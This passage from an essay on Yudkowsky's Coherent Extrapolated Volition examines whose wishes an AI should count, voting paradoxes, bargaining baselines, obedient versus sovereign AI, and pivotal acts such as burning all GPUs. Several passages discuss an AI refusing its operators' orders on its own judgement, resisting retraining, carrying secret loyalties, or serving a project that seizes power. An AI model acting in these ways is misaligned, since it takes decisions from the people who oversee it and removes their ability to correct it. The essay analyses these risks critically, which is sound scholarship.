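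One of Häggström's readers replied in Swedish that what is good for us might be the whole sequence of choosing a goal, meeting unexpected obstacles, overcoming them, and reflecting on how we have grown. If so, the step from F₁ to F₂ fails. For a climber, the summit is worth striving for, but being flown there would not make her future better. The reader added that a more complicated account of a good life would be harder to give to an AI.

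That reply deals with the electrodes but not with every possible conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the use of utility functions in AI for neglecting the possibility that human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. Someone choosing between life as a musician and life as a doctor may find that neither is better, yet the two are not equal, since a slightly higher salary for the doctor would not settle the choice. More knowledge and thought might never settle it either, because the question may have no answer.

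On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these choices, but we could still help by letting the person pick from all three at once, or by leaving the toppings alone and making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. He argues that an AI should likewise ignore the questions on which wishes don't cohere. If it found no agreement even that people shouldn't be killed to make paperclips, the programmers should suspect that they had badly defined what counts as a wish.

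This is a good answer for the most basic wishes. People can have inconsistent preferences about pizza and still clearly want to live. But the more people's other values conflict, the less CEV can do beyond preventing disasters, and the less guidance it can give about what should come afterwards. If programmers can blame the definition when the answer is surprising, they also have an excuse to keep changing it. Yudkowsky tried to limit this by letting the AI vary only how far it extrapolated and which of two orders it used for the steps. If neither order produced agreement, the AI should conclude that humanity did not want anything in the relevant sense, and fail.

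### Progress or drift

Even if people's extrapolated wishes agreed, they might agree on something worse than what people want now. Values change through fashion, wealth and propaganda as well as through good arguments. People tend to see past changes as progress because they judge them by the values that resulted. A prediction of what humanity would believe in a thousand years might therefore reflect only drift in its values rather than moral progress.

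On Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that not every change in what people want is an improvement. He rejects simply asking what a future civilisation would think, partly because the AI's own actions would affect the answer. He would count only changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. For example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a civilisation. A man who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes he is acting from kindness, might change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions and found mostly bitterness.

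These restrictions would exclude many kinds of drift, but arguments can also persuade people of things that are false. A mind that considered millions of arguments would meet many that were clever and wrong, and the order in which it met them might affect which ones it believed. Suppose that each step of an extrapolation has an independent 95% chance of being an improvement. The chance that twenty steps are all improvements is then about 36%. This is a strong reason to give distant wishes less weight, as the demoted rules would have done.

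If the order in which people hear arguments changes the values they reach, Yudkowsky would have the AI treat the difference as spread and keep the options open. But comparing several orders would not catch an error that every order led to, such as a fallacy that no human mind could resist.

### Predicting people without creating them

An AI might be unable to predict people well enough, or might do so only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations were conscious. Conscious simulations could suffer, and shutting them down might kill them. To predict what eight billion people would want by simulating fifty years for each of them, the AI would have to run 400 billion years of simulated life.

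Yudkowsky replied that we often predict our friends' reactions without creating new people in our heads. The AI would estimate general features of the result without needing to follow every thought. It also might not need to predict individuals very well, because a population can be easier to predict than any of its members. For example, he thought it might be accurate enough for the AI to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal.

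This is plausible for errors that differ from person to person. If each of eight billion people independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the total would almost certainly be within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 80%. The four-point range in his example must therefore come mostly from errors that affect everyone, such as a mistaken theory of how people respond to moral arguments. Modelling more people would not reduce those errors, and an AI that did not account for them would be far too confident in its estimate.

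Yudkowsky was less confident about the ban on conscious simulations. He worried that it could bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting. To obey the ban, the AI would need to predict which simulations people would decide are conscious, but the ban might prevent it from making that prediction. He did not yet have a solution.

### Where the proposal stands now

No existing system implements CEV. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls it the ideal use of a superintelligence for anyone extremely confident that they can give it complicated aims, but says that nobody should try it with their first superintelligence. The AI would have to act on its own with no fixed end to its task, and terms such as "know more" involve many value judgements. He thinks the builders might first need to make an AI that learns goals, then teach it to do what people mean, and only then ask it to carry out CEV.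 He recommends building a more limited AI before attempting any of this. In a 2023 note, he added that humans of present intelligence probably should not attempt CEV, however long they had to think about it.

He is pessimistic mainly because the engineering has to be done under pressure. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says that people could overcome all the difficulties he lists in aligning AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But the first critical attempt has to work, and a procedure as complicated as CEV can fail in many more ways than a limited task can.

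In 2026, writers on the forum LessWrong were still disputing whether Yudkowsky had disowned CEV. Some of the confusion comes from the 2004 essay, where he called what he had written "already obsolete" and said he might scrap CEV entirely the following year. But he had just revised the rules about agreement and influence, and he kept the plan to extrapolate what humanity wants. He has rejected CEV as a first project, but he later defended it as an ideal, which makes it hard to maintain that he abandoned it.

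People now often use "CEV" more loosely, to mean what an idealised version of one person would want. In April 2026, a LessWrong user called habryka argued in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that being a dictator does not make someone so bad at reflection that their extrapolated wishes would be worse than those of a random non-human mammal or a current language model. He would prefer an AI that followed his own values, but thought it much better for someone to win the contest to build such an AI than for no one to. Extrapolating one ruler's wishes leaves out both the search for agreement and the equal weight for everyone else. If the ruler then imposed the result on the world, it would be a hijacking, even if his extrapolated self were wise.

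## What designers still decide when they leave the outcome open

Before an AI could look for humanity's shared wishes, its designers would have to tell it who counts as part of humanity and how much agreement makes a wish shared. It could not ask people to settle these questions, because it would not yet know whom to ask or how to combine their answers.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) writes that designers must decide whose views count (standing), how the AI finds out what those views are (measurement), and how it combines them into one decision (aggregation). He argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, since it can reconsider them only by using the method they gave it. Similarly, men who already had the vote decided whether women should have it. Designers must make at least two more choices: what each person gets if people can't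 agree (the baseline), and when the AI treats an answer as final (the stopping point).

### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive and let them decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. The main argument for this on Arbital is political. Rival builders and governments will have to accept some boundary before the AI runs, and they might all think of "everyone alive" without discussing it. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. He found that people who had to meet a stranger in New York, without being able to agree on a place, often chose Grand Central Station.

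A commenter on Arbital replied that other boundaries are just as easy to defend. A rich person could propose to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist to count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children to count future generations. People could argue for any of these, but a Schelling point only has to stand out more than its rivals, and equal votes for living people are already familiar from national elections. They are less familiar between countries. In the United Nations General Assembly, each state has one vote, whether it has ten thousand people or more than a billion.

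Infants are among the living, but they have few views to extrapolate and, as Yudkowsky noted, no wish yet to grow into ordinary adults. What an infant "would want" therefore depends on the upbringing that the designers have the AI imagine. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, so this choice affects many votes.

Arbital would count animals' wishes only if people's extrapolated wishes favored doing so. Anyone who cares strongly about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them, and few people would care as strongly about harming them. Including animals at the start could be hard to undo, because chickens alone outnumber people about three to one and their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. These are good reasons for caution, but this approach leaves animals dependent on human goodwill. Baum gives the example of farm robots that learn their values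 only from people. Such robots might treat livestock even worse than human workers do, because the workers feel some pity.

Leaving out the dead seems easier to justify. Arbital says that the living can include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, if they think it fair, and that he cannot complain if they don't. If the dead had equal votes, the living would hold only about 7% of the total.

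Future people will have to live with the result, but the result also determines which of them will exist. Suppose one plan leads to a hundred trillion people and another to none. If all the possible people have votes, the plan that creates them wins easily, whatever the living want. If possible people have no votes, the living may use up resources that later generations need. Philosophers haven't settled how much possible people should count. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes proofs that no way of ranking populations of different sizes can satisfy several principles that each seem hard to reject.

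Equal votes would also reward people for copying themselves, a problem Bostrom and colleagues warned about in elections among digital minds. If one man made ten billion copies of himself in a world of eight billion other people, he and his copies would hold about 56% of the votes. The designers could refuse to count copies, but Baum likens this kind of exclusion, when AIs are denied the vote merely because they would win, to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. The copies could instead share one vote. That seems fair on the day he makes them, but after fifty years they might differ as much as brothers, who each get their own vote.

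The same incentive exists without copying. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that people who wanted to influence such an AI could try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. If the designers counted everyone alive on some past date, including those who have since died, no group could increase their share of the vote by multiplying or killing. But this rule would exclude everyone born later, so it suits a first decision better than a permanent arrangement.

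### The case for a selected group

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on LessWrong, suggests extrapolating the wishes of Nobel Prize winners, except Peace Prize winners, rather than those of all humanity. It argues that scanning seven billion brains might cost too much and that some people would refuse. A small group of similar people would also disagree less, so the AI would be more likely to get an answer. The post also argues that laureates are more likely than people in general to become kind on reflection, and that denying everyone else a vote matters very little compared with how good the future is.

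Readers replied that the extrapolation already makes everyone cleverer, which removes the laureates' main advantage, and that success in science is poor evidence of good character. One also worried about relying on people with similar backgrounds and "unusually large egos".

Another proposed a lottery, which would meet the objection about cost without letting the designers choose favourites. A random sample of 10,000 people would usually show, to within about one percentage point, what share of humanity holds a view. It would serve very small groups badly, though, since a people of 80,000 would have about a 90% chance of having nobody in the sample.

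Without the objection about cost, the case for laureates depends mainly on the claim that they are better judges. The post admits that its author would want al-Qaeda programmers to consult all of humanity rather than their own wise men, but sees no reason to follow the same rule. The author may be right about the laureates, but anyone confident in their own judgement, including the al-Qaeda programmers, could use the same argument.

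### How to find out what people want

Once designers know whose wishes count, they must decide how to find out what those wishes are. One measure of how much people care about the future is a discount rate, the percentage by which they value a benefit less for each year they must wait. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found rates ranging from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit worth 100 in fifty years counts as about 2,200 today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. The rates varied partly because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but Baum thinks much of the variation came from the studies' methods.

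Even one person can give different answers. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If her self-driving car learns by watching her, it will speed, but if it asks her how people should drive, it will go slowly and save energy.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what a person would want after learning and thinking more, but the designers must still decide what kind of thinking counts. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to imagine people maturing together, because he thought company makes people nicer. Baum objects that groups also suffer from groupthink and favouritism, and that philosophers have produced much of their best work alone.

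Reflection may also fail to improve people's values. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. The example proves little about CEV, because one person's unusual conclusion would count for almost nothing among eight billion people. A harder case would be an extrapolation in which nearly everyone came to agree with Benatar. Most designers would probably conclude that the method had failed, and they might be right, but they would be judging it by their own standard.

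### One set of preferences, three winners

Suppose the AI knows exactly what everyone wants. Nine people must decide what to do about the nearest stars. Plan A is to leave them alone, plan B is to settle a few, and plan C is to settle them all.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If the plan with the most first choices wins, A wins with four votes. If the plan with the fewest first choices drops out and the other two go to a run-off, B drops out, its two supporters switch to C, and C beats A by five to four. If voters compare the plans two at a time, B wins, because it beats A by five to four and C by six to three. If everyone must support the same plan, no plan wins.

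Each of these rules gives every person one vote, and under each the AI understands all nine people perfectly. But a designer who knew their preferences could get any of the four results by choosing the rule.

B has a good claim to win, since it beats both rivals and is nobody's last choice. But comparing plans in pairs doesn't always produce a winner, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If three people rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

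In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule based on rankings avoids every problem of this kind. He considered five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might meet:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
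- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on where they place C.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that when a finite number of people rank three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Each rule in the example breaks at least one. Counting first choices places A above C, but it would place C above A if B's two supporters came to prefer C to B, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and C. Pairwise voting can produce a cycle, and requiring unanimity leaves many options unranked. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who called the conditions in such theorems "very mild conditions of reasonableness".

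CEV does not fit Arrow's framework exactly, because it leaves people's options open where they disagree instead of ranking everything. It also counts how strongly people want things, which rankings leave out. Suppose the nine people score each plan from 0 to 10, and the plan with the highest total wins. The four supporters of A always give 10 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, and everyone else gives 0 to A.

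| Scores from C's three supporters | Scores from B's two supporters | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C 10, B 2 | B 10, C 3 | **40** | 30 | 36 |
| C 10, B 2 | B 10, C 9 | 40 | 30 | **48** |
| C 10, B 9 | B 10, C 9 | 40 | **51** | 48 |

The rankings are the same in every row, but the winner changes. Scores can also settle Condorcet's circle, because one person may care much more than the others. But someone has to decide whether one person's 10 means as much as another's. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict driving, the AI could record two conflicting, infinitely strong wishes. Designers could cap the strength of a wish, but that would misrepresent both people.

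Designers may choose a rule without noticing. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that attempts to align AI with human values often combine people's views without saying so. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, was an early example. People who talked to Tay more often had more influence over it, so a few persistent users soon taught it to be obscene. Seth Baum thinks that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

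### What people get if they do not agree

If an AI does nothing when people disagree, they get whatever would have happened without it. Suppose nine people would all rather have any of three plans than none, but they hold out for different favourites. Under a rule requiring unanimity, they get no plan, which is the result they all like least, so they would do better to bargain.

A designer who leaves the outcome to bargaining still settles most of the division by choosing the baseline, which is what each person would have if the talks failed. People compare each offer with that baseline. Suppose one person has 80 units of wealth and another has 10, and by cooperating they could have 100 between them. If the baseline is what they have now and they split the gain of 10 equally, they end up with 85 and 15. If the baseline is nothing for either of them, an equal split of the gain gives them 50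 each.

Arbital uses a bargaining model that Bostrom devised for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates can concede on issues they care little about to gain influence on those they care about most. An AI could give delegates to people instead of theories. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. This sounds fair because everyone has the same chance.

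Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals people should give an AI, found that it could be disastrous. Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. For each member of the majority, a future run by a fanatic is worth −100, a future run by anyone else is worth +1, and an empty future is worth 0. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

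The majority would therefore accept an empty future to avoid the lottery. The fanatics could demand, in return for not creating a hell, that the AI use everything in the universe as they wish, and the other 99% would be slightly better off agreeing.

If a fraction f of people are fanatics and their rule is worth −h, the lottery is worth less than nothing whenever

f > 1/(1 + h).

At h = 100, the fanatics need just under 1% of the population. If the hell were worth −1,000,000, about 8,000 people worldwide would be enough. The procedure rewards hatred by giving people more bargaining power the more harm they want to do.

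In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's argument was more than enough reason not to use this baseline. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem was not reliably clever enough to carry out CEV, and that this might include himself. The objection defeats only this baseline, not CEV as a whole. But the mistake was in a detail that looked technical and even-handed, and it could have given the worst people in the world control over the future.

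One response is to limit how negative any outcome's value can be. If the hell counted as no worse than −50, the lottery would be worth +0.49, and the fanatics could demand much less. But they would regain their power if they made up 2% of the population. The limit would also make the AI ignore some of the difference between a bad future and a far worse one.

Another response is to choose a different baseline, such as having the AI do nothing if people fail to agree. Fanatics would then have no chance of becoming dictator, and so nothing to threaten people with. But this baseline would favour people who are already comfortable, like the owner of the 80 units. If a rival project were about to destroy the world, it would also favour people who don't much mind dying, because they could hold out longest.

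Cederborg suggested changing which wishes count. If a wish is about Steve, the AI would consider it only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wish to torture him would then have no weight, even as a threat. But an inquisitor might sincerely believe pain will save Steve's soul, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as concern. The rule might also stop people from asking the AI to restrain a murderer who objected. Cederborg offered the rule as a direction for research, and thought giving people influence over wishes about themselves was necessary but far from sufficient. The rule would protect individuals from the majority, but it would also build a right into the first procedure, which Yudkowsky would not let programmers do.

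### When to stop

People's extrapolated wishes may keep changing the longer they think. Suppose 40% of humanity would support a plan after a year's reflection, 60% after ten years, and 45% after fifty. Under majority rule, the plan passes only if the designers end the extrapolation at around ten years.

Designers could let people's wiser selves decide when the AI should stop extrapolating, but the AI needs some idea of wisdom before it can find those selves. Yudkowsky proposed starting with people's current judgements, asking what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more, and then asking those wiser selves the same question, until the answer settled. It might not settle, or it might do so only after the extrapolated people had become incomprehensible to the real ones. The designers would then have to set a limit themselves.

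Designers must also decide when to give up their own power to stop the AI. If they give it up too early, nobody can correct a design error, but as long as they keep it, they have a veto that nobody else has.

### Starting together or apart

Yudkowsky chose a collective procedure partly to make these choices easier to correct. He called the move from a collective procedure to an individual one a "one-way hatch" because people who started with separate procedures would have no shared way to adopt a collective one.

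History suggests that separate parties can sometimes unite later. The thirteen American states started as a loose union whose founding agreement could be amended only if all of them consented. They replaced it with a much stronger federal government by agreeing that nine states were enough to start the new system, and Rhode Island stayed out until 1790. Separate individuals could also form a union, but a few who refused could stay outside it. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only about 37%. For billions of people, it would be practically zero.

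Moving the other way is easier only if the people in control allow it. Suppose 60% of people benefit from a rule that lets them govern the other 40%. Under majority rule, the minority can keep asking to live separately and never succeed. Yudkowsky's argument shows only that a collective procedure can correct mistakes that most people regret, and a majority that benefits from this rule may never regret it.

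An individual procedure also requires collective decisions. Someone has to decide who counts as an individual, who gets which resources, and when one person's actions harm another. Yudkowsky feared that the programmers would have to get all of this right for ever on the first attempt. But they could include a rule that let two-thirds of people change the boundaries, just as a collective procedure could give each person a veto over some matters. The main choice is how many people it takes to change each kind of rule. Lowering that number makes the designers' mistakes easier to correct but gives minorities less protection.

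### Whether the first choice washes out

If people can revise everything later, the designers' first choice might not matter. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting points might all lead to nearly the same result, or to different results that are each stable by their own standards. Voting rules can produce either outcome. For example, they lead to different results if 60 people out of 100 want to decide everything by simple majority and 40 want to require two-thirds. The starting rule determines how many votes are needed to replace it. If the group starts with simple majority, it keeps that rule by 60 votes to 40. If it starts with two-thirds, it keeps that rule too, because 60 votes are too few to change it.

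If 80 of them wanted simple-majority rule, they would reach it from either starting point. Self-correction can therefore undo the designers' first choice when nearly everyone would come to reject it, but that choice may last where people remain divided.

Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting points and results to see whether one was clearly the best. But it would judge them by people's extrapolated wishes, which is the method it had started with. If no result stood out, he was content with any that gave people a good place to live. That would be reasonable if every plausible starting point led somewhere good, but the random-dictator baseline looked plausible and could have led somewhere bad. Correcting that baseline later might have been impossible, because the fanatics could have used the same threat when people bargained over how to change it.

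A delay can matter even when self-correction works. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted by about two to one in favour. For the twelve years in between, Swiss women lived under national governments they had no part in choosing. An AI that made irreversible decisions in its first hour could do far more damage before anyone corrected it.

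### Less control or none

Designers can also defend themselves by choosing the rules before they know who will benefit. We think a politician who draws electoral districts after studying how each street votes is more to blame than an official who draws them without knowing. Similarly, designers who can't predict the results of their choices aren't using those choices to get their own way.

How much control designers have over the outcome depends on how well they can predict it. If each of the five choices had four reasonable options, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 possible designs. Designers who could foresee all the results and pick their favourite would have ten bits of control, about six times the 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky would allow for three attempts. As AI improves, designers will find it harder to claim that they can't foresee the results, because a project could ask its own system what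 each design would produce. Designers should therefore fix the rules early and in public, while they still can't tell which ones suit them.

But ignorance makes designers less selfish without giving them a right to decide. A stranger who tossed a coin to settle whether you had an operation would gain nothing from the result, but the decision would still be yours to make.

Baum concludes that consulting society at most reduces how far designers impose their own views. He thinks this weakens the case for consulting it, and that a project might as well consider programming in an ethical theory, because the same choices matter either way. If copies were numerous enough and each counted fully, an AI that maximised everyone's happiness and an AI that counted everyone's wishes might both do whatever suited the copies.

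His argument shows that these choices can matter more than whether a project consults anyone at all. The two approaches still differ, because a procedure lets people reject its designers' views on most questions, and perhaps replace the procedure itself, whereas an AI with a fixed theory would have a reason to resist such changes. Deciding less for other people is also less wrong, even for designers with no right to decide any of it, just as taking three of a hundred disputed coins is less wrong than taking them all.

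Leaving the outcome open therefore greatly weakens the charge of hijacking, but a project can't escape it through design alone. Any rightful claim to choose the remaining rules would have to come from other people. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls choosing an aggregation rule a "thorny problem", but points out that the law already offers some guidance. For example, a trustee with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially. A project that borrowed such rules would at least be using standards it hadn't written itself. It could also ask the public to choose, although someone would then have to decide who could vote and how to count the votes. No first decision has been authorised by everyone, but a voting rule that billions of people already use and know how to change has a better claim than one that fifty programmers chose without asking anybody.

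## Proposals that postpone the decision

If an AI is going to work out what humanity would want, its designers have to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. A project could avoid most of those choices by leaving the question for living people to answer later. Until then, the AI would do something more modest, such as following orders or keeping the peace. But somebody would have to hold power during that time, and that person could hijack the future before anyone answered the question.

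### Obedient AI

The simplest version is an AI that does what its operators tell it and lets them correct it or switch it off. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out a series of orders, each of limited scope. If told to cure a disease, it stops when the disease is gone and waits for the next order. Arbital contrasts this with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement, as an AI running CEV would.

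Obedient AI may also be easier to build. It can ask its users what an ambiguous order means, and it needs no more power than the task requires. Its builders have to explain what counts as doing one task safely, which is probably easier than explaining everything people value. Arbital suggests this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* adds that operators could work with the system to keep it safe as it became more capable. Since the system has no goals of its own, its builders do not choose an outcome for anyone.

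But whoever gives the orders can choose one. Arbital calls this an "ongoing moral hazard". The users of an obedient AI face temptation for as long as they use the system, whereas the builders of a Sovereign face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power. Limiting the scope of each order doesn't help much, because a coup can consist of limited orders, such as mapping the army's computer networks, finding the flaws in them, imitating the defence minister's voice, and stopping the trains for one night.

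People also might not give every order themselves. In a discussion below Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that consulting a person about every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that predicts what the person would say. Yudkowsky thought it much easier to build a cautious system that carries out a stated order and reports any large side effects it expects. Predicting orders could also make hijacking easier, because a minister would never have to put an illegal order into words, a step that leaves a record and may make him lose his nerve.

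The opposite approach is to build an AI that refuses some orders. Developers now write refusals into the rules for their own models, and an AI that refused to help with a coup would restore a check that human soldiers have sometimes provided. But an AI that refuses its operators on its own judgement takes part of the decision away from people. If its judgement is bad, it might obstruct an elected government lawfully putting down a revolt. If it also resisted correction, nobody could fix the mistake, and the result could be an AI takeover.

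An AI could refuse an order without resisting correction, like a conscript who won't fire on a crowd but submits to arrest. Unlike a mutineer, it would not be seizing control, because people could still retrain it. But a hijacker who controls the training could then retrain it until it obeyed. Its refusal would stop him only if retraining couldn't remove it, and then the rightful operators couldn't remove a mistaken refusal either.

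Mistaken refusals could far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is part of an attempt to seize power, and that the AI recognises 99% of such orders but also wrongly refuses 1% of innocent ones. Out of 10,000 orders it would refuse about 101, and only one of those would be part of a real attempt. Operators would get used to overruling it, usually with good reason. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same decision, so a million of them might all refuse or all obey, whereas a general who wants his troops to fire has to persuade thousands of people who each decide for themselves.

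The most promising proposal is to separate the power to give the AI orders from the power to change what it refuses. The head of a project could command the AI, but changing its refusals would require agreement from, say, the company's board, a court and a regulator. The AI would still accept correction, but not from one person acting alone. This works only if those bodies can tell what the AI has learned, and they might miss a secret loyalty.

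### A limited system first

Yudkowsky came to favour using an obedient system briefly and for one purpose. On Arbital he recommends that the first AI be a limited one that performs a fairly simple task and gets humanity out of immediate danger. He suggests that everyone in the project might agree in advance to try CEV next. In *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, he wrote that he would settle for an AI that could finish a single decisive task without killing nearly everyone, and stressed that it need not share human values exactly.

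Such a task is a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for events that settle matters in humanity's favour or make a good outcome much more likely. Curing cancer would not count, because companies would go on building dangerous AI. Scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running them as software at 10,000 times normal speed might count, because each would have 10,000 years to work on making AI safe in one ordinary year. A limited AI could also stop anyone from building a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a while. To illustrate how drastic this might have to be, Yudkowsky usually gives the example of burning all GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI.

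MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning for postponing the decision in a fundraising appeal that worked backwards from a good future. It thought nobody yet knew what the best long-run future would be, and that people who tried to decide under severe time pressure would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It concluded that humanity needs a stable period in which to learn and think, and that somebody must first end the immediate danger from AI. MIRI expected a project to do this with a safe AI that was only as powerful as the task required.

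This plan responds to the worry about hijacking by having the project act once and then leave the long run to others. But for a time the project would have more power than any government. MIRI listed "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good" among the conditions such a project must meet, and did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions.

### Critch's objections and the replies

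In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed with much of this. He thought AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first safe project let all the others carry on, one of them would probably cause it eventually. But he denied that the first project should therefore shut the others down by force.

Much of the harm he feared would come years before any sabotage. A company that plans to sabotage everyone else has to hire people who will tolerate treating outsiders as enemies. Other organisations will avoid working with it, and its own staff will start to suspect colleagues who express doubts. When the company has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before rivals can defend themselves. Staff who leave will spread word of the plan, and frightened rivals will take more risks to build such a system first.

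Critch also thought the plan rested on a bad inference, because the project does not have to do everything itself. It will probably develop alarming abilities before it has AGI, and it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who could help regulate the technology. He wanted humanity to have some way to disable hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AI developers to plan it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that frightening demonstrations often change nothing. For example, biologists had shown that they could make viruses more dangerous, but governments had not banned such experiments. About a year later he conceded that this was somewhat too pessimistic, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work. His main argument was that, even if intending a pivotal act does harm, one team is far more likely to carry one out alone than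 to get every major government to do so together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the fear and panic that would lead up to it.

A different commenter asked what the team would do the day after it destroyed the world's chips. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and countries would rebuild their factories, so the team would have to defeat their armies and then either govern the world or win over existing governments. Wentworth suggested that AI-written propaganda might avoid a war, or that tiny machines could keep destroying chips on their own. The commenter thought that propaganda on that scale would amount to governing the world, and that people would find ways around the machines. This is the most damaging point in the exchange for anyone worried about hijacking, because if one act is not enough, a project that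 meant to intervene once has to keep ruling.

Critch then offered an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He imagined a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable any hardware running a rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Different states and companies would design, build and install separate parts of it. This would change the world as much as a pivotal act, but no single institution would be responsible for the change.

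Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal would require a global dictatorship, and that it sounded gentler than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. A ban does need enforcement, but nearly all states have accepted international limits on nuclear weapons, with inspections, without a global dictatorship. Those limits failed to stop North Korea, which signed the treaty, left it and built a bomb. They have been worth having anyway, but a single failure of an AI ban could be fatal if it led to a superintelligence that nobody could control.

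Others debated whether to discuss pivotal acts at all. One participant in the debate over Critch's second essay said that stigmatising the idea would be dangerous, because if an act became necessary, a team would attempt it at the last minute without thinking it through. A sceptic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Some people doubt that heroic acts ever resolve complicated situations. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* includes the reply that AGI would be so new that the lack of past examples proves little. By the same reasoning, cases of past rulers giving up power are weak evidence about whether a project with AGI would do so.

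MIRI has since moved somewhat closer to Critch's position. According to a footnote quoted from *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's leading answer is for humanity to coordinate worldwide to prevent powerful AGI until people find a way to become more intelligent. This would still postpone the decision, but through governments acting together.

### Making temporary power end on time

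Whoever holds emergency power usually has a large say in when the emergency ends. The Roman Republic dealt with this by appointing dictators for at most six months, and for centuries they left office on time. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an invading army and was back on his farm in about two weeks. But those dictators depended on citizen soldiers, and the other magistrates stayed in office. By the time of Julius Caesar, legions were often more loyal to their general than to the state, and in 44 BC he became dictator for life. An army of obedient AI systems could be even more loyal to whoever controls it than Caesar's legions were to him.

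Good character is a weak safeguard if the emergency lasts. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the people in charge decide to keep their power permanently, perhaps because a new leader takes over or they find a new excuse. The chance that they are still willing to hand it over is then about 74% after ten years, 22% after fifty and 5% after a hundred.

A project could make its power lapse unless others renewed it. For instance, its computers could stop working unless several governments signed a new licence every month. This is safer than giving the governments a right to cancel the power, because a divided or frightened committee often does nothing, and here doing nothing would end the project's control. The governments would have to set the system up while the project still needed their permission. They would also have to trust that an AI strong enough to stop every rival could not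 forge their signatures. MIRI wanted the first system to have as few abilities as possible because extra ones make it harder to keep safe. Limiting its abilities would also make it harder for the project's leaders to escape their deadline.

A fixed deadline is also dangerous, because the power might run out while rival projects could still build something lethal. The delay could also be shorter than planned. In the title of a 2024 post listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, Thomas Cederborg warns that shutting down all competing projects might not gain much time, because of "internal time pressure". Such pressure might arise if leaders feared losing control to their own colleagues and hurried to settle the future while they still could.

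One of Critch's readers suggested a contract in which AI projects would promise to stop work if the first to succeed asked them to, and the winner would promise to treat the others well. This would give the winner some authority over those who signed, but none over the billions of people who did not. Nobody could enforce the winner's promise unless the winner's power could lapse.

### The long reflection and viatopia

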